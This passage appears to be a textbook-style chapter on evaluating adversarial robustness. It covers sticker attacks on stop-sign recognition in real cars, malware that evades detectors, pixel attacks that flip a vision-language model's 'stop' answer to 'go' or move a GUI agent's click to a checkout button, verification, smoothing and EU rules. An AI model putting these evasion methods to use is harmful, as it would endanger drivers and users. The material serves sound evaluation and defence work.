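Someone who attacks a camera from outside can't set individual pixels, but they can print an *adversarial patch*, a small area with a freely chosen pattern, and stick it on an object. The threat model then limits the patch's size and position instead of setting an ε for every pixel. The pattern must work from different distances and angles and in different light. Its colours must be printable, and the changes must be large enough for the camera to register.

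The attacker can handle the changing view by optimising the average loss over many views, as in the attacks on randomised defences. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used this approach on road signs. Their method, RP2, minimises

λ × size of the change + printing penalty + average loss over views,

where the loss is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen label, and λ sets the weight of the first term. The views include real photographs from different positions, as well as copies with simulated changes in cropping and brightness. The printing penalty is zero if a printer can reproduce every colour.

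To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first ran the attack on the whole sign, with an ℓ1 penalty that concentrated the changes in the most vulnerable areas. They then repeated the attack on those areas alone and shaped the stickers to look like graffiti so that people would ignore them.

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". They first photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier gave that label for every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph. The classifier gave the same wrong label on 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Without the stickers, it had recognised the sign in every frame.

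Eykholt and colleagues tested a classifier rather than a whole car. They had built the classifier themselves, had full access to it and cropped each image to the sign by hand. With random crops, the attack's success rate fell to 70% for producing the attacker's chosen label and 90% for producing any wrong label.

A car also has to find the sign in the scene, using an *object detector* that draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, and Eykholt and colleagues then extended RP2 to attack a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

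### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They used four recent car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, they tried to hide the sign from the car with three published attacks, each made on two substitute models, for a total of 30 combinations.

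The researchers ran each combination three times, at 5 mph on an empty car-park roof on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the stop sign before passing it or the speed limit on passing it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, detector version | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
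| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Overall | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful combinations worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. Results in the original papers predicted poorly which attack would work. FTE had the highest published success rate and had reportedly fooled a commercial car, but it failed on all four models.

The two percentages in the last row don't measure quite the same thing, because the original papers counted video frames on research models and Wang and colleagues counted whole passes by a car. They also had to rebuild all three attacks because the original code wasn't public. Each combination was run only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in 12.5% of tests. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work occasionally, but it's very unlikely that many of them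 work often.

### The cars' memory of signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that some of the gap came from the cars' memory. To test this, they showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its position, however long that takes.

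Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could memorise the real sign, while a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. If there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at them with independent probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then

hiding success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

appearing success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

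The number of moments is the detection distance divided by how far the car travels while memorising a sign. A car that detects signs 30 metres away, drives at 12 metres per second and takes half a second to memorise a sign has 30/(12 × 0.5) = 5 moments. If every p is 50%, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

The table applies this calculation to white-box hiding attacks on research models, averaged over several speeds and memorisation times.

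| Attack | Average success per frame | Lowest rate in any 5-metre range | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 succeeded on every frame between 25 and 30 metres but on only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would probably detect the sign. Accounting for memory can also reverse which attack appears more successful. Counted by frames, SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack, but with memory the estimates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing.

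These estimates assume that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. But bright sunlight or a badly printed sticker may affect the attack throughout the car's approach, so an attack that works once is more likely to keep working. Hiding would then be easier than estimated, and faking would be harder. The all-or-nothing results on the cars fit this pattern, although all three runs were done in similar conditions.

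Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that was fooled twice had it. Differences between the substitute models and the cars' own models probably account for much of the rest.

A sign display is still simpler than a car that steers itself, because the car's response changes what its camera sees next. *Beyond Crash* (2026) argues for testing this *closed loop* of seeing and driving as well as single-frame accuracy, and cites an attack in which marks on the road made a lane-keeping system drift. A one-degree steering error looks small in one frame, but at 15 metres per second it moves the car sideways by about 1.3 metres in five seconds if nothing corrects it.

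### Inputs that have to stay valid

Many malware detectors first convert a file into a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests. A *feature-space attack* changes this list directly, while a *problem-space attack* changes the file itself. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains that the distinction doesn't matter for images, because altered image features are trivial to turn back into a picture. For programs, there may be no file that matches the altered list, and an arbitrary change to the file itself will usually break the program.

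Suppose a detector gives an app 3 points for sending text messages and 1 for reading contacts, and subtracts 1 each for using a calendar, playing music and showing maps. It blocks any app with a positive score. A malicious app that sends expensive texts and reads contacts scores 4. A feature-space attack can bring the score to 0 by removing the text-message feature and adding the calendar feature. But an app that no longer sends texts can't do its damage. If the attacker can only add harmless functions, the lowest possible score is 4 − 3 = 1, and the detector blocks every version.

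McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, list four conditions that an altered program has to meet:

- The attacker could make the change in practice.
- The program keeps its malicious behaviour.
- It looks plausible to someone who inspects it.
- The change survives the detector's preprocessing.

McFadden and colleagues' attack on Android malware detectors transplants code from harmless apps into malware. It uses only the detector's output labels and has an average success rate of 78.8% across seven detectors. The set of available code pieces limits the attacker as ε does for images, so they gave every attack in their comparison the same set. Adversarial training reduced the success rates of two white-box attacks to below 17%, but the protection weakened when the attacker gained code pieces that the defender hadn't trained on.

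McFadden and colleagues know in advance how each piece of code changes the features, so they can search without rebuilding the app at every step. An evaluator who uses this shortcut should still build and run a sample of the final apps, since pieces that work separately may conflict when combined.

Some detectors run the program and record its API calls, which are its requests to the operating system. A program may make different calls each time it runs, so a change calculated for one run can fail on the next. To handle this, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024), in *Tarallo*, attacked either the longest of several recorded runs or several runs at once. They only added calls, because removing any could break the program.

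The researchers' attack succeeded 99% of the time in feature space against two detectors. When they altered the real files and ran them again, it succeeded up to 99% of the time, and 89% of the altered files kept their original behaviour. If both figures describe the same files, 88% to 89% evaded the detector and still worked, so the feature-space result overestimated the rate of useful attacks by about 10 points. This attack was designed for real files, and the gap could be much larger for one that ignores the rules real files must follow.

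In payment records, some fields depend on others. Suppose a fraud detector uses the amount of a payment, the average of the last ten payments and the ratio between them. For a $900 payment and an average of $30, the ratio is 30. A feature-space attack might lower the ratio to 5 and leave the other two fields alone, but no real payment could produce that record. A thief could instead make six payments of $150. The first has a ratio of 5 and the others have lower ones, but the detector might flag six payments in one day. The evaluator should create whole sequences of payments and recalculate every field from them.

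### Models that read images and text

A *vision-language model* takes a picture and some text and answers in text. It writes its answer one *token* (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a logit. The evaluator can therefore treat each choice of token as a classification with a very long list of labels.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this with PaliGemma 2, an open model. The model receives a photo of a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?" and answers "stop". The attacker knows the model's parameters and can change the photo but not the question. The attack uses PGD to maximise

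logit of "go" − logit of "stop",

which is the margin loss with two tokens in place of two labels.

| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | Higher token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | "stop" |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | "go" |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | "go" |

The same method also made the model answer "eject". The designer of a stop-or-go system may not have planned for that answer, so the evaluator should check how the rest of the product handles it. The demonstration used one photo and gives no general success rate. NVIDIA also tried restricting the changes to a patch, but found the patches so brittle that they were unlikely to work as real stickers.

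*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) tested a related attack on a larger scale, against two open models that look at a screenshot and an instruction and decide where to click. The models write the position in digits, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Ordinary cross-entropy ignores the place value of each digit, even though changing the first digit of 950 by one moves the click 100 units and changing the last digit by one moves it only one unit.

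To make the click miss, Ran and Zhao calculate the average position implied by the digit probabilities and move it as far as possible from the right one. This loss is less suitable for sending the click to a particular button, because the average can differ from the digit the model writes. If the digits 1, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36, the average is 5, but the model writes 1. For targeted attacks, they instead raise the probability of each target digit directly, giving the hundreds digit 100 times the weight of the last digit.

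| Goal and model | Best earlier loss | Loss based on the click |
|---|---|---|
| Miss the right button, OS-Atlas | 58% | 75% |
| Miss the right button, UGround | 42% | 73% |
| Hit the attacker's button, OS-Atlas | 13% | 45% |
| Hit the attacker's button, UGround | 16% | 63% |

In one example, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the attack moved a click from a quantity box to the checkout button. An evaluator who used only the earlier losses would have greatly underestimated the danger. But the attacker in this test had the model's parameters and could alter the whole screenshot, while a real attacker might control only an advert. The results also don't show how often the attack would work on commercial models.

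### Why text is harder to search

PGD works on images because a pixel, unlike a word, can change by a tiny amount. The gradient describes the effect of a small shift in the numbers that represent a token, but there may be no other token nearby. Trying every option isn't possible either. If an attacker may replace ten tokens, each with any of 50,000 others, there are about 10^47 combinations.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks has become harder to do well since researchers turned to large language models. They report that automatic searches over text are often little better than random search, and that people still found stronger attacks by hand. A failed automatic attack on a language model is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier.

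Researchers also have no agreed ε for text. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, while rewriting every sentence may preserve it, so the number of changed words doesn't reliably show whether the right answer should stay the same. Researchers often set no limit on the input, which makes attacks hard to compare. Rando and colleagues mention artificial limits, such as a fixed number of added words, as one way to make the problem measurable. Such limits would have the same weakness as small-change tests on images, because a high score is little evidence of robustness against attackers with other options.

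The third difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a free-form answer has to be judged, and evaluators often use another language model to do this. Rando and colleagues warn that these judges are less reliable than people and may themselves be open to attack. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can also score nearly perfectly without stopping the answers that the judge misses.

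Normally, an attack can only overstate robustness, but a faulty judge can make the result understate it too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed. If the judge detects 90% of the successes but also counts 3% of the failures as successes, it reports 18 + 29 = 47 successes, more than twice the true number. The evaluator should have people check a random sample of the answers, including those the judge counted as failures.

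The success rate of attacks on a language model's safeguards is meaningful only when reported with the permitted inputs, the judging rule and the exact version of the system. The version matters because the developer of a commercial model may change it without notice, making the result impossible to reproduce.

### Metrics for other kinds of output

Accuracy is enough when each input has one label. *Evaluation Metrics*, from the documentation for the robustness-testing library HEART, distinguishes *robust performance*, measured on all attacked inputs, from *adversarial performance*, measured only on those the model originally got right. The model in the earlier example has a robust accuracy of 60% and an adversarial accuracy of 600/900 = 67%.

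An object detector can miss an object, invent one, give it the wrong label or draw the box in the wrong place. The usual measure is *mean average precision* (mAP). A box counts as right if it has the correct label and overlaps the true box closely enough. Evaluators measure the overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require at least 0.5. A 10 × 10 box that is 2 units too far to the right passes, with an overlap of 80/120 = 0.67, but at 4 units the overlap drops to 60/140 = 0.43 and the box fails.

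The evaluator then sorts the boxes from most to least confident. At each correct box, they calculate *precision*, the share of boxes so far that are correct. In the simplest version, the *average precision* for one kind of object is the sum of these values divided by the number of real objects, so a missed object adds zero. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all kinds of object.

The next table shows the calculation for a set of pictures with four stop signs. The first attack hides a sign, and the second adds two false signs with high confidence.

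| Situation | Boxes, from most to least confident | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Right, right, wrong, right | (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.69 |
| One sign hidden | Right, wrong, right | (1 + 0.67)/4 = 0.42 |
| Two false signs added | Wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right | (0.33 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.33 |

The second attack lowers the score further, although the detector still finds the same three signs. For a car, missing a real stop sign may be much more dangerous than braking for a false one. An attack can also add a hundred false signs without changing average precision, as long as they all have lower confidence than every correct box. The car may still react to any that exceed its confidence threshold.

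HEART recommends separate measures for objects the detector misses, objects it reports that aren't there, and objects it mislabels. The evaluator should calculate each rate at the product's confidence threshold and compare it with the rate on unaltered pictures.

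## Bounding the true error and reporting the result

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, because it may have missed some errors. A lower bound requires proof that errors don't exist. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the model is proven to give the right label under every permitted change. Some proofs are exact, and others hold with a stated statistical confidence.

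Suppose an evaluator attacks a classifier on 1,000 images and then tries to prove that it is robust on the images that survive.

| Result | Images | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack, or broken by one | 459 | No |
| Proved correct under every permitted change | 400 | Yes |
| Neither | 141 | Unknown |

The robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 40% and 54.1%, and the worst-case error is between 45.9% and 60%. The midpoint of each range has no special meaning, because the 141 undecided images could all be robust or all be vulnerable.

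Both figures have to describe the same model, images and threat model. A proof for changes of up to 8/255 also covers changes of up to 2/255, and an error found at 2/255 also counts at 8/255, but neither holds in reverse. If an attack breaks an image that has a proof, either the proof is wrong or the attack and the proof used different setups.

### Proving that no error exists

*Formal verification* calculates limits on a network's outputs that hold for every permitted input at once. Most of the networks it handles use *ReLUs*, units that replace negative values with zero. Suppose the input x can be any number from −1 to 1, and a tiny network computes

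h₁ = max(x, 0), h₂ = max(−x, 0), margin = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is valid but too loose to rule out an error, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

The verifier can fix this by splitting the range at zero. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ is 0. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ is 0. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the model is right for every permitted x.

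*Bound propagation* calculates limits layer by layer, and *branch and bound* splits the problem until those limits are tight enough. With enough time, a *complete* verifier either proves that an input is robust or finds an adversarial example. But 100 ReLUs that could each be on or off have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so verifiers usually run with a time limit and leave some inputs undecided.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

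Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools. The competition had 30 sets of problems, up from 25 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Many of the problems concern adversarial changes to images, while others concern aircraft, power grids or databases.

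The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551. An evaluator can start with this simpler approach, which takes less compute, and run the full verifier only on the images it leaves undecided.

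The 94% doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN could verify 94% of the images in an ordinary test. Some problems involved very small networks, and the organisers of other problem sets removed the easy cases. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems involved changing only one pixel. The two vision transformers each had fewer than 80,000 parameters, far fewer than the transformers in commercial products.

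A better guide is a test in which α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be easy to verify. The last column below adds the undecided images to the certified ones. This total is an upper limit on robust accuracy, provided the verifier settled all the remaining images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs with 200 labels.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
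|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

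At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's. The wide network may still be more robust, because the ranges for their true robust accuracy overlap. It is also harder to verify, and low certified accuracy can result from slow verification as well as from a weak model.

These networks also give up a lot of clean accuracy. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 93.7%. It is probably also more robust than the networks in the table, but its 73.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255 is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while the standard network's 35.5% is a lower bound.

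A verifier is a program and may contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. Agate's developer attributes these to a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and had no recorded errors.

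In 2026, the organisers began requiring counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly, with no allowance for rounding. The same rule is sensible for adversarial examples. A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because people usually discover it only when another tool finds an error. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. Until then, an evaluator can run a second, independently written verifier on the certified images.

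### Certifying with random noise

*Randomised smoothing* can give certificates for networks that are too large to verify. It turns a network into a new *smoothed classifier*, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each entry is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

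R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the top label to a noisy copy, and must be above one half. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, a σ of 0.5 and a p of 0.9 give R ≈ 0.64.

The formula comes from considering the worst network that fits the known probability p of the top label. An attacker's change δ shifts every noisy copy of the input by δ. This shift lowers the top label's probability most when the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, in which case the probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

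| Size of the change in ℓ2 | Lowest possible probability of the top label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

Beyond 0.64, another label could become the most common. The three-entry linear classifier used earlier has a flat boundary, so its certificate is exact. With σ = 0.5, the classifier gets about 69% of noisy copies right, and the formula gives R = 0.245, which is the true smallest distance to the boundary. A neural network may be robust to larger changes than the certificate covers.

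Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears. New copies are needed because the label won on the first 100 partly by luck.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence. If the label appears 90,300 times, the limit is about 0.900.
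4. If the limit is above one half, report the label and R. Otherwise, give no certificate.

An image counts towards certified accuracy if the label is right and R is at least the budget. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test of 1,000 images should produce no more than one false certificate on average. The number of copies also limits R. With σ = 0.5, R can't exceed about 1.2 with 1,000 copies or 1.9 with 100,000, even if every copy gets the same label.

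The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a product that runs the original network once on each upload gets no guarantee. To use the smoothed version, the product has to process many copies of every input and sometimes decline to answer. In tests on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier declined on 12% of unattacked images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker may also be able to make it decline more often without causing a wrong label.

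More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. In 2019, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and a clean accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%.

An ℓ2 certificate also gives only a weak guarantee against ℓ∞ changes, because small changes to every entry add up to a large ℓ2 distance. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on a 224 × 224 image.

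### Sampling error

So far, the range of 40% to 54.1% applies only to the 1,000 images tested. If the evaluator chose them at random, they can also estimate the result for other images from the same source. For a measured share r and n images, the 95% interval is approximately

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

At 54.1%, the sampling margin is ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images and ±1.0 with 10,000. To allow for sampling error with 1,000 images, the evaluator lowers the floor to 40 − 3.0 = 37.0% and raises the ceiling to 54.1 + 3.1 = 57.2%.

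The formula fails when the share is close to 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the formula gives an interval of ±0, although the attack could still fail on up to about 0.3% of images in general.

Comparing two models on the same images gives a much more precise result than comparing two separate intervals. Suppose model A correctly classifies 541 images under attack and model B correctly classifies 520.

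| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 508 | 33 |
| A fails | 12 | 447 |

If the models had faced different random samples, the 95% interval for the difference of 2.1 points would be ±4.4, and B might easily be the better model. But they faced the same images and gave the same result on 955 of them. Only the other 45 affect the difference, and its standard error is

√(33 + 12 − 21²/1,000)/1,000 ≈ 0.67 points.

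The interval is now 2.1 ± 1.3 points, so A's lead under this attack is unlikely to be due to chance. The same calculation can compare two attacks on one model if the evaluator has kept the result for every image.

None of these intervals accounts for the error caused by a weak attack. On 10,000 images, the 66.9% first reported for bilateral adversarial training would have an interval of only ±0.9 points, yet AutoAttack showed the reported figure was at least 40 points too high. Testing more images gives a more precise estimate of how often an attack fails, but doesn't bring that estimate closer to the true robust accuracy.

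### What the report should contain

A useful report lets someone else repeat the test or prove its result wrong. The next table shows an example report for the classifier with 141 undecided images, using illustrative numbers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Image classifier 2.3, tested without the product's resizing step; weights and checksum attached |
| Threat model | The attacker wants any wrong label, knows the weights and may change each colour value by up to 2/255, with no limit on attempts |
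| Inputs | 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, chosen at random before any attack; list attached |
| Attacks | AutoAttack with default settings, then targeted Auto-PGD on the survivors with 400 steps and ten restarts; software versions and random seeds attached |
| Checks on the attacks | Targeted Auto-PGD found 98% of planted errors, against 6% for a random attack; doubling its steps broke no more images |
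| Attack results | 812 images right without an attack, 552 after AutoAttack and 543 after both attacks |
| Verification | α,β-CROWN, up to six minutes per image: 400 proved, errors found on two more, 141 undecided |
| Sampling | 95% limits for similar images: 37.0% to 57.2% |
| Not tested | Larger changes, other norms, cropping and the full product |
| Who ran the test | The developer's own staff; no outside group has repeated it |
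| Files | Attack code, every successful altered image and the result for each image |

The counts let readers recalculate the percentages and see what each stage contributed. Critics can start with the listed 141 undecided images, since each one they break lowers the ceiling by 0.1 points. If they break any of the 400 certified images, there is a mistake in the verifier or the report.

If the developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders can't check a white-box result. The report should say so, and the developer can let an independent laboratory repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement.

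For smoothing, the report should also state σ, the number of noisy copies and the confidence level. If the system has an unusual defence, the report should describe the adaptive attacks, including the ones that failed.

The evaluator should also word the conclusion no more strongly than the evidence allows.

| Evidence | Supported wording | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and verification, as above | "On these 1,000 images, robust accuracy is between 40% and 54.1% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255." | "The classifier is 54.1% robust." |
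| Attacks only, with 459 errors found | "The worst-case error on these images is at least 45.9%." | "Attackers will fail 54.1% of the time." |
| Attacks only, with no errors found | "The attacks listed here found no errors." | "The classifier has no adversarial examples." |
| Smoothing certificates | "The smoothed classifier's label is certified within the stated ℓ2 radius, with 99.9% confidence for each image." | "The network is certified against attacks." |

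### Standards and legal duties

Published standards can help an evaluator organise a test, but the evaluator still has to choose a threat model. IEEE 3129-2023, *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition*, gives test specifications and indicators for common image corruption and adversarial attacks. According to the AI Standards Hub's entry, outside laboratories can also use it to score an image-recognition service. IEEE published a similar standard, 3168-2024, for language-processing services.

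The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) sets out a methodology for using formal methods. The evaluator still has to decide which changes a proof should cover and how many inputs need one. A general standard also can't supply the adaptive attack for a defence invented after the standard was published.

The EU's AI Act legally requires robustness in systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples.

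Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no norm, perturbation budget, attack or minimum score. An evaluator therefore has to choose the test and explain why it suits the system's risks.

The Act's vocabulary can also cause confusion because machine-learning researchers treat adversarial examples as a robustness problem, while Article 15 lists them under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" mainly for errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance, and finds shortcomings in the provisions. A developer would be wise to report attack results separately from tests on natural corruption, and to say which legal requirement each addresses.

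These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the AI Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. When the Commission proposed the delay, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said standards and guidelines should be ready before the duties began, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

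Many existing systems may never have to comply. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explained before the amendment was adopted that the Act does not apply retroactively. A system that reaches the market before the relevant date generally falls under these rules only if someone later modifies it significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.
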